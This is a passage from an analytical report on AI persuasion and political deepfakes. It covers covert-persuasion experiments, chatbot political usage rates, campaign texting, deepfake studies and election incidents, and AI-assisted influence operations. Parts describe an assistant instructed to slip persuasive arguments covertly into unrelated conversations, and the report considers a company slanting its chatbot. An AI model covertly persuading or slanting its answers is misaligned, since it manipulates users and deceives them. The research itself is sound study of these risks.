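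Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade, although the British experiments showed that such training can help. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks, and the researchers had warned them that they might encounter persuasive material. The assistant's web searches were not skewed towards sources that favoured its side.

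The sample was also more Democratic than the electorate. Half of those assigned to a group were registered Democrats and 16% were Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states. It's hard to say whether this made the effect larger or smaller. In the open conversation, supporters of basic income moved almost twice as far as opponents (0.42 SD vs. 0.22 SD). With covert argument, opponents seemed to move more (0.057 vs. 0.022), perhaps because arguments for the policy were easier to work in than arguments against it.

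The experiment is good evidence about an assistant that drops brief remarks into conversations on other subjects, but weaker evidence about a company that slants the full answer whenever a user asks about politics. That second case would be closer to the social media test, and its effect would depend on how often people ask.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

During the eight weeks, about 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' own platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. An assistant would have had about a sixth as many natural openings to discuss immigration as to discuss the economy.

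Politics also comes up rarely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. Only about 0.01% of conversations asked whom or what to vote for.

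*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used a narrower definition of politics and data from April and May. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same as home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

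General elections produce a much larger rise. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), the figure across the company's products was just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one covers a single day and the other several weeks.

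All these percentages count conversations, so they don't show how many people asked at least one political question. Users of other chatbots may also behave differently. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. That is roughly a fifth of all adults, who together could ask many election questions even if each person rarely asks one.

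Velez and colleagues expect the people who do ask to be the most politically engaged, who in Zaller's model are also the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for a presidential race, but Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A committed Democrat may know how she will vote for senator but know nothing about the candidates for county judge. If she asks a slanted chatbot about them, it may sway her because she has hardly any prior attitude to protect. It would then have shaped a choice she hadn't yet made rather than changed her mind.

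### What it costs to start a conversation

For a campaign that wants to talk with voters openly, the obstacle is instead the cost of getting them to start a conversation. For their cost framework, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an ordinary YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

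They then tried to recruit people for political conversations with a chatbot. One set of ads on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, simply invited people to chat. It cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. A second set offered $1 for taking part. The researchers also worked out the cost of conversations on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money.

To turn these prices into a cost per persuaded voter, they used an earlier experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Right after people talked to a chatbot, their support was about 13 percentage points higher than in a comparison group, and a month later it was still about 5 points higher. So they assumed that 100 conversations would win five lasting supporters.

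| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid conversation on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper under assumptions that strongly favour them. The video had a similar lasting effect in the survey, but Chen and colleagues cut it to 1% of its size, the lowest figure any expert gave, and did not reduce the chatbot's effect. At the experts' median of 14%, the YouTube advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may overstate what chatbots can do, and they noticed that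 people recruited on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta.

Chatbots have improved since then. In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign-style video on the same tuition question. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. That doesn't change the conclusion, and better arguments can't persuade people who never start a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (about 0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot.

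### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

During the midterms, some campaigns tried to start such conversations by text message. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, the company that texted voters in Wisconsin, tells its clients to open with a short introduction and a question. It worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, reaching about half that number by July.

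The companies' own figures suggest that texting has the same bottleneck as the Meta advertisements. Vector Political told NPR that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Convos had a similar rate in Wisconsin. Both companies sell the service, so their figures are unlikely to be too low.

In some of these conversations, the chatbots answer questions about a candidate's positions or record what voters care about rather than try to change minds. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, who is "pretty against AI" but used it so that more voters would feel heard. To win there, a Democrat has to convert some Republicans as well as mobilize Democrats, but nothing published shows whether any Republicans wrote back.

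California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters at the outset when they are texting with AI. OpenAI bans political advertisements on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Campaigns can still use models with looser rules, including those anyone can download. Bayar warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026) that the chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

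Covert persuasion can have a larger average effect than open conversation if it reaches more people, even when it moves each of them far less, as *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* would lead one to expect. Suppose that one voter in 100 replies to a campaign's text, and that the conversation moves that person by 0.36 SD, as the open conversation about basic income did. Averaged over everyone who received the text, the effect is 0.0036 SD. The covert assistant moved its users by an average of 0.034 SD, almost ten times as much.

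That comparison favors the covert assistant, because its users were paid to keep talking to it and the issue was an easy one. It also leaves out any effect the first text has on people who read it but don't reply. But it explains why the eight-week experiment's small result matters more for a company with millions of regular users than for a campaign, which has to win each conversation separately.

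## Political deepfakes in experiments and elections

Political deepfakes offer false evidence, usually that a politician said or did something disgraceful, whereas the chatbots described so far persuade people with arguments. Some viewers believe a clip but don't mind what it shows, and others doubt it but still think less of the politician. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether people believe the fake, whether it changes their opinion of the politician, and whether either depends on the party they support.

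### Deepfakes compared with text and audio

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, surveyed 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal in which Senator Elizabeth Warren seemed to say something damaging. Participants got the scandal as a deepfake video made from a hired impersonator's performance, as audio, as text, or as a comedy skit in which the impersonation was obvious. For comparison, some people saw a real attack ad against Warren, and others saw neither the ad nor the scandal.

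According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video and the text each deceived 42% of their audiences, and the audio deceived 44%. Nieman Lab, which covered an earlier version of the paper with slightly different figures, reported that 30% believed even the skit. Much of the apparent deception therefore had little to do with the technology. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the scandal, but the format made little difference within either party.

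Dutch research has produced similar results. *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* reports an experiment with 1,244 people in which a deepfake was no more persuasive than the same disinformation in writing. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, Hameleers (2024) found that fake videos were no more credible than the same falsehood in another form.

The effect on opinions of Warren is less settled. In the earlier version of the analysis, people who saw the deepfake rated her 4.5 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who saw no fake. They rated her 2.9 points lower than people who read the story as text, which implies that the text lowered her rating by about 1.6 points. The difference between video and text just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 6 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people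 believe the story about as readily in text as in a deepfake, but much weaker evidence that the two lower her rating equally.

The deepfake also did not hurt Warren significantly more than the attack advertisement did. But she had left the race months before the survey, and few participants are likely to have cared much about her chances.

### Real footage that people call fake

The same participants then watched eight short news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Even the most politically knowledgeable got only about five of the eight right. Just 21% spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump resigned shortly before the election.

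Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at spotting fakes but differed much more in recognizing real footage. The table gives the share of each party who correctly believed a video was authentic. The figures in the last row come from the earlier version of the paper.

| Real video | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president | 20% | 50% |
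| Trump urging Americans to be careful about COVID-19 | 58% | 81% |
| Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong | 87% | 51% |

Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, attributes this to motivated reasoning. That is probably part of it, but a Democrat who had heard Trump play down the virus for months also had good reason to doubt a clip in which he urged caution. The task may also have made people more suspicious than usual, because they knew some of the videos were fake.

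Someone who dismisses a true but embarrassing story as AI-generated keeps the opinion she had. Deepfakes can therefore help preserve existing views even among people who have never watched one.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that politicians and other public figures may gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend". Some of this gain came from people who were not already their supporters. But the claim was less believable when the scandal was on video than when there was only a written report.

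Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions to two recordings during Sudan's civil war by reading about 100 of the most-liked replies to each of two posts on X. In 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a real recording of him was AI-generated, and 91% of the replies rejected the claim. In 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-made recording in which the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to plan an attack on civilians.

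Although 82% of the replies to the presenter expressed distrust of his post, only about a tenth of the reasons people gave involved AI. More often they distrusted the presenter himself or supported the army. Others took the recording to be real and defended it, arguing for instance that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned stood near military sites. The most-liked replies to a post are a poor guide to what Sudanese people in general thought, but these replies do show that people can believe a fake without turning against its target.

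### Fakes that damaged their targets

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggested that a politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos worsened people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician and made people less willing to vote for them, but text-only fakes did not. Videos made with ordinary editing techniques, or "cheapfakes", did as much harm as AI-made ones, so the extra harm seems to come from video in general rather than from AI. A journalist's fact-check removed much, and sometimes all, of the damage.

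*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) points out that the politician was fictional. Participants therefore had no prior attitude to defend, and the video supplied most of what they knew about the person. The effect is closer to a bad first impression than to conversion or reinforcement. That is a realistic danger for an unknown candidate in a local race, but the result is weak evidence about how a deepfake would affect views of a president.

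*AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* also used an invented politician. Among 1,904 Americans, sexually explicit AI images lowered the politician's ratings for trustworthiness and competence and made participants less willing to vote for them. The effects were larger for male politicians than for female ones, which the researchers had not expected.

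An Irish experiment, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, tested deepfakes of real politicians. Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could. They then showed 443 people a damaging fake story about either Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each person also saw a true story about the other politician.

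Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that a video made with a paid service reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 23%, and an audio version reduced it by 31%. These figures measure the drop in willingness to vote for him, not the share of voters he lost. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Each politician had a different story, so the experiment can't show whether people had firmer opinions of McDonald or her story was less damaging. Each comparison was also small, because the 443 participants were spread over two stories and several formats.

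The better fakes produced more false memories. Six percent of the people who read the fake story as text said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for the cheaper audio and video versions and 25% for the paid video. Yet more than three-quarters of participants correctly picked out the fake story when the researchers asked them at the end, and between 86% and 92% did so in a follow-up a week later. A third of participants also called a true story fake.

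### Damage without belief

Viewers' doubts about a deepfake don't fully protect the politician it targets. In 2021, Hameleers and three colleagues followed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands for about a week, and reported the results in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Americans watched either a genuine speech or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathized with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch deepfake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigration.

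*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought worse of both politicians. Among Americans, a second viewing made the damage worse without making the clip more believable. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. The deepfakes did not change viewers' broader politics, and Americans did not view the riot more favorably after hearing Pelosi seem to defend it.

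Fact-checks made participants even less likely to believe the clips but did not repair the politicians' reputations. This seems to contradict Dan's result. One possible explanation is that people had no reason to dislike Dan's invented politician apart from the false accusation, so correcting it removed that reason. Most viewers of the Pelosi clip already doubted it, so telling them it was fake added little.

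Weikmann and colleagues found a similar pattern with 802 Austrians in 2023. They used four videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was authentic, and the other three supported a false claim that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees: a real clip with a false caption, a cheapfake that spliced in audio from other interviews, and a deepfake with a voice imitator. On a seven-point scale, people rated the deepfake's credibility at 2.4, compared with 3.8 for the authentic video. But only the deepfake clearly hurt her, lowering her average integrity rating from 4.06 to 3.54, or 0.30 SD. The cheapfake lowered it to 3.75, and the difference between the two fakes could have been due to chance.

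*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* and *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) lead to opposite expectations about outrageous fakes. Lucas argues that the more scandalous a deepfake is, the fewer people believe it, which limits the scandal it can cause. The 2024 experiment tested plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. People believed the plausible one more, but the implausible ones did more harm to the politician.

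Some people may still believe a clip that has low credibility on average. The 0.52-point fall in the Austrians' average rating of von der Leyen could have come entirely from people who were fooled by the deepfake. This would happen if one in five took it seriously and lowered their ratings of her by 2.6 points, while everyone else's ratings stayed the same.

To rule this out, researchers would have to show that ratings also fell among viewers who were sure the clip was fake. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because people who spot a fake differ from people who don't. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether credibility explained the false belief about refugees and found no sign that it did, but the test was exploratory and looked at a different outcome.

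### Did the harm fall on supporters or opponents?

Ratings of Pelosi and Buma dropped most among people who had supported them. Critics' ratings barely changed, mainly because they were already very low and had little room to fall. Still, the supporters' reaction counts against the idea that partisans refuse to accept anything bad about their own side.

A Democrat who rates Pelosi lower because a deepfake shows her siding with the rioters hasn't been converted, though. She has the same opinion of the riot as before and is judging Pelosi by it, for something Pelosi never said. She might support another Democrat or stay home in November, but the clip gives her no reason to vote Republican. Her rating of Pelosi would probably recover within days.

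An earlier Dutch experiment pointed in the other direction. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) made a five-second deepfake of a leading Christian Democratic (CDA) politician joking about the crucifixion. They showed 278 people either the fake or the original clip. The politician's average rating was 4.31 out of 7 after the fake and 4.62 after the original. The difference in the party's ratings could have been due to chance.

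After seeing the deepfake, people who had not voted for the CDA in the previous five years rated the politician 0.42 points lower, compared with only 0.06 points lower among CDA voters. Dobber and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning protected the party's voters from the deepfake's influence. If so, the deepfake mostly lowered opinions among people who already didn't support him, which would be closer to reinforcement than to changing minds.

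But the experiment included only 60 CDA voters. The difference between the two drops is 0.36 points, with a margin of error of more than half a point either way, so the two groups may have reacted identically. Dobber and colleagues also found that very religious CDA voters thought worse of both the politician and his party after watching the fake. That result is weak evidence because it comes from only 24 people, 14 of whom saw the deepfake. It is worth testing in another study, though, because these voters had the most reason to find the joke offensive.

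Prior attitudes to the topic of the clip may matter as well as attitudes to the politician. In an exploratory analysis, Weikmann and colleagues found that the deepfake hurt von der Leyen more among people with stronger anti-immigration views. They describe this as reinforcing negative judgements of her, since the fake showed her welcoming refugees from Ukraine. *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* also found effects among people who already leaned towards the position its disinformation supported.

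### What could explain the different results

The table compares the main results for real politicians. For the two studies that used seven-point scales, it converts the drop into points out of 100.

| Target of the fake | Participants | Comparison | Drop in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren | about 5,700 | No fake | 4.5 points |
| CDA politician | 278 | The original clip | 5 points |
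| Ursula von der Leyen | 802 | An authentic video of her | 9 points |
| Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma | more than 3,000 | A genuine speech | Largest among supporters, mostly gone within a week |
| Simon Harris | 443 (with McDonald) | A true story about him | 23% or 31% less willingness to vote for him |
| Mary Lou McDonald | 443 (with Harris) | A true story about her | No effect on willingness to vote for her |

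By Coppock's rule of thumb, the drops in the first three rows are similar to the effect of an opinion article, or somewhat larger. These drops look more alike than the studies' conclusions do. Barari and colleagues called their deepfakes unexceptional because the effects of text and attack advertisements were not clearly different. Most of the other researchers asked a different question, comparing their fakes with genuine material about the same politician. If a genuine speech improves a politician's rating, the gap between the fake and the speech will overstate the fake's harm.

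How well people know the target probably matters too. The experiments with invented politicians found clear damage, while the Warren experiment found damage of a few points. But McDonald and Harris are both familiar figures in Ireland and only one of them suffered, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

Which party's supporters react to a deepfake may depend on what the politician seems to say. Pelosi's fake speech offended Democrats, who had liked her, while a fake in which she called for much higher taxes might have annoyed Republicans and pleased some Democrats. Someone who wants to demoralize the other side's supporters would choose the first kind of clip, and someone who wants to anger their own side would choose the second. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here randomly varied the message while also measuring party loyalties beforehand.

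None of these experiments measured turnout or any other political act, and they tested only damaging fakes. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* analysed Purdue University's database of political deepfakes and found that most did not aim to mislead anyone. Some were satire, and many flattered a politician. A flattering picture of a candidate seems more likely to please existing supporters than to win over opponents, but these experiments can't confirm that.

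### Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian election

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, measured how much AI-generated imagery circulated around the vote on 28 April 2025. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April and ran the images through a detector. Their definition of "deepfake" covered any AI-generated image, including memes and artwork, so it was much broader than fake footage of a real person.

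The detector flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-made. In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, it had correctly identified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of AI-made ones. If those rates held here, about 6.6% of the images would be AI-made, and roughly one in eight flagged images would be real.

A language model estimated each account's political leaning from its five most recent posts. The detector flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those from left-leaning ones. Part of that gap arose because left-leaning accounts were much more common on Bluesky, where accounts of any leaning posted few AI images. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%, and on Bluesky they hardly differed.

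About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, although right-leaning accounts' images were more often defamatory or conspiratorial. AI images made up 7.9% of the images collected from X but received 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The accounts that posted the most tended to have few followers. Six months later, users or X had taken down similar shares of the AI and ordinary posts (13.8% and 13.0%), so takedowns don't explain the AI images' low share of views.

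Fabricated images realistic enough to pass for news photographs were an exception. They were less common but drew more views than most other political types, so an average can hide a single convincing fake that spreads widely.

The study also covered only images, not videos, and only six days of a longer campaign. It excluded reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. Its view counts don't show who saw the posts. If right-leaning accounts have mostly right-leaning followers, their attacks on the Liberals mostly reached people who already disliked the party, and could have reinforced that dislike while changing few minds. Livernoche and colleagues did not measure viewers' opinions, so this is only a plausible reading.

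### The fake video of James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, and falsely accused him of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the real man whose identity the video used said it was not him. The video faked a witness rather than Talarico himself.

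The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video on its first day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had spread a similar false accusation against Minnesota Governor Tim Walz during the 2024 campaign.

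The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did the AI summary at the top of Google's search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter. Both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier. Few reliable sources had covered the accusation yet, so the tools could find little except the accusation itself.

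In the Warren experiment, people believed the text version of a scandal as readily as the video. If that also holds for chatbots, their written answers could have convinced people who would have noticed something odd about the clip. The answers would also have reached people while they were checking whether the story was true. But the number of voters who asked is unknown, and most of them had probably heard the accusation already.

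### Why an election result can't show what a fake did

The Talarico video was not the only fake in the race. In September, his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, had released an AI-made video of Talarico delivering a fictional sermon (The Advocate, *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake*, 2026). In mid-October, an audio recording spread with the false claim that Talarico had checked into a health care facility, when he was at home with the flu (Saul, *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't*, 2026). Voters also saw months of advertising, news and argument about everything else. The video's effect can't be isolated from all of this, because no one can observe the same election without the video.

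Even a real effect would be too small to see in the election result. Suppose 300,000 of the video's viewers were Texans who had not yet voted, and one in 100 of them switched from Talarico to Paxton, which is a generous assumption for a single clip. Those 3,000 switches would change the margin by 6,000 votes. If eight million people voted, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and pre-election polls often miss the margin by several points.

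The election result could not show whether the video worked. If the race were close enough for 6,000 votes to matter, many other things could also have decided it, and even if Talarico won, he might have won by more without the video. The fake could also have turned some voters against him and others toward him, with the two effects cancelling out in the total.

Politicians are also biased judges of how much a deepfake mattered. Researchers at Utah Valley University note that those targeted often say the fakes swung the election, while those who benefited tend to play them down.

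A randomized experiment during a campaign would give a clearer answer, but researchers would have to show voters a damaging lie about a candidate. Dobber and colleagues ran their experiment outside an election and told participants the truth immediately afterwards.

Fakes meant to keep people from voting are somewhat easier to study, because official records show who voted. In January 2024, about 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them to skip the state's primary. A researcher with the list of numbers could compare their turnout with that of similar voters who received no call. There is no list of the people who saw a video on X, and because the ballot is secret, no official record shows how they voted.

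## What each answer implies for the dangers of AI persuasion

Someone who wants to swing an election has to change opponents' minds or bring out supporters. Starting a riot requires only a few sympathizers who will act, and getting a dangerous AI system released may require persuading only one official. These harms have different *threat models* (accounts of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what means), so evidence about one harm may have little bearing on the others.

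### Winning over enough voters to change a result

Campaigns, their wealthy backers and foreign governments could all try to use chatbots to win over voters on the other side. They would have to get a chatbot talking with enough of these voters, change how those people planned to vote, and hope the change lasted until polling day.

Suppose a state with 5 million voters holds a referendum on universal basic income. The yes campaign has a chatbot as persuasive as the open one in the eight-week experiment, which moved voting intentions by 21 percentage points. The shift in the result is the share of voters who talk to the chatbot multiplied by 21 points. To gain half a point, the campaign needs about 2.4% of voters (0.5 / 21), or 119,000 people, to talk to it.

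If one text in 100 leads to a conversation, as the texting companies report, the campaign would have to send about 12 million texts, more than two for every voter. The 21 points also came from people who heard the case against their own view. If half the state already favours basic income and the campaign can't tell who they are, it will waste half its conversations and need to talk to 4.8% of voters instead.

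The table shows how the answer changes with the contest, the timing and the opposition.

| Situation | Net effect per conversation, in points | Share of voters needed for a half-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income, just before the vote | 21 | 2.4% |
| Basic income, a month before the vote | 8.4 | 6% |
| Basic income, five to ten months before the vote | 3.1 | 16% |
| Harris against Trump, just before the vote | 2.1 | 24% |
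| Harris against Trump, a month before the vote | 0.7 | 71% |
| Basic income, against a rival with equal reach and an equally good chatbot | 0 | No share is enough |
| Basic income, against a rival with equal reach but two-thirds of the persuasiveness | 7 | 7% for each side |

For basic income, the later rows assume that 40% of the effect remains after a month and 15% after five to ten months, roughly as in the British policy experiments. For the presidential race, they use the 2.1 points that the pro-Harris chatbot added to Harris's share and the estimate that a third of the effect remained after a month. Those decay rates come from opinion scales, and voting intentions may fade at a different rate. The 2.1 points are an average over everyone, including people who already backed Harris, so 24% is better compared with 4.8% than with 2.4%. Even with that comparison, the polarized presidential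 race takes about five times as many conversations.

When rival campaigns use the same tools, only the difference in how many voters they reach affects the result. A yes campaign that talks to 5% of voters gains half a point if the no campaign talks to 2.6%, and nothing if both talk to 5%. The last row assumes the no campaign uses people as persuasive as the elite debaters, whose effect was about two-thirds of the AI's. In practice those debaters could never hold 350,000 conversations, so a campaign without AI would lose far more from reaching fewer voters than from weaker arguments.

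These figures mostly support Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future because political views are hard to move, people are wary of political messages, and every message competes for scarce attention. He also expects people to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. He compares fears about AI persuasion to earlier fears about Cambridge Analytica, which later research largely undermined.

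His point about attention has the best support. The claim that firm views barely change has weaker support, since British opponents of a policy changed their views more than anyone else and many believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds. People discount a chatbot they think is biased, but most of the effect remained even after the strongest warning.

Simon's argument is also weaker for small contests on unfamiliar questions. In a county with 100,000 voters, 2,400 conversations would shift the vote on a ballot measure by half a point if opinions on the issue were as easy to change as opinions on basic income. A local campaign could plausibly arrange that many conversations, and its opponents might have no chatbot.

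### Invented journalists from Iran

Foreign operators also have trouble reaching an audience, and some try to solve this by publishing in outlets that already have one. In October 2026, OpenAI reported one such operation, which it called "Bogus Bylines". According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators wrote their instructions in Persian and had ChatGPT revise articles and draft the cover letters to editors. They published under the names of seven invented authors, most of them supposedly American, and set up social media accounts for them.

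According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 articles published between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen small and medium outlets. The articles became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran. OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, so at least one article appeared after the ban. An editor may have been slow to publish it, or the operators may have moved to another tool.

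NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Another posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section where anyone can publish without prior review. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write prose that legitimate outlets would accept.

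The same operators also posted comments on social media, including dozens of hostile replies to the broadcaster Iran International. Most got a handful of likes, many from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns on a six-step scale, and according to Iran Journal, OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. One outlet that shared the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but nobody knows how many of them read any of the articles.

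An earlier operation that built its own outlet did much worse. OpenAI found that the main X account of "Newstop Africa", which used AI-made videos, had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its most popular video got 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that the material spread further. Better writing seems to help an operation mainly by getting its work past editors whose outlets already have readers.

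None of this shows whether readers changed their minds. People who choose a site critical of American policy may well have opposed the war already, and the articles would then have reinforced their opinion. The operators' figures don't help either, because they reported view counts for the posts they had commented under as if they were view counts for the comments.

### Driving the two sides further apart

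This harm could result from each party using chatbots to address its own supporters, without anyone planning it, though a foreign government might also encourage it. It can also happen without backfire. Suppose support for a policy averages 80 out of 100 among its supporters and 20 among its opponents. A chatbot that argues for the policy and moves everyone up by 5 points leaves the gap at 60. Two chatbots that each talk only to people who already agree, and move them 5 points further toward their own side, widen it to 70.

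The danger depends on which messages people choose to listen to, and the experiments don't measure that because they assign the chatbot at random. Kim's experiments on health care give some cause for concern, since hostile articles drove Democrats and Republicans apart. A campaign that told its chatbot to insult the other side might have the same effect.

For now, the large companies' chatbots don't simply agree with partisans. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, gave six of them false claims about elections, drawing on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual slips.

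The same tests went much worse with images, audio and video. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognize fakes, even ones they had generated. When the researchers repeated the image tests in October 2026, Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now responded with cartoons.

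A forged memo about ineligible voters is most useful to someone who already believes fraud is widespread and wants something to show a person who doubts it. The Brennan Center did not test the images on voters, but the Warren experiment found that people may believe the claim just as readily without a picture.

### Getting sympathizers to act

If AI persuasion mostly mobilizes people who already agree, a persuader such as a charity, a party or a violent movement only needs to find those people and give them a reason to act now. The petition experiments are direct evidence that this works for easy acts.

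AI persuasion that mostly mobilizes people who already agree could mislead politicians who use petitions to judge public opinion. If a group's signatures double because it has started using a chatbot, a minister may conclude that support for the cause has doubled when hardly anyone has changed their view. Whether a chatbot can raise turnout in the same way remains unknown.

Extrapolating from petitions to extremist violence would be a mistake, because signing takes a minute and requires almost no sacrifice, while an attacker can lose their freedom or life. The chatbots had smaller effects when participants had to give up even a few pence.

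But small average effects aren't very reassuring here either, since an attack needs only one person. Suppose that long conversations with a chatbot led one sympathizer in 10,000 to violence. An experiment with 15,000 participants, about as many as the petition experiments had, would be expected to produce only one or two cases even if all were sympathizers, and no ethics board would approve it. Researchers would have to study this danger through criminal investigations and chat records, which can show what a chatbot told an attacker but not what the attacker would have done without it.

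### A company that slants its own chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot, or a government that can pressure such a company, doesn't need to recruit anybody. Slanting the chatbot's answers can affect an election only if many people use it, a slight slant moves them, and few of them notice and leave.

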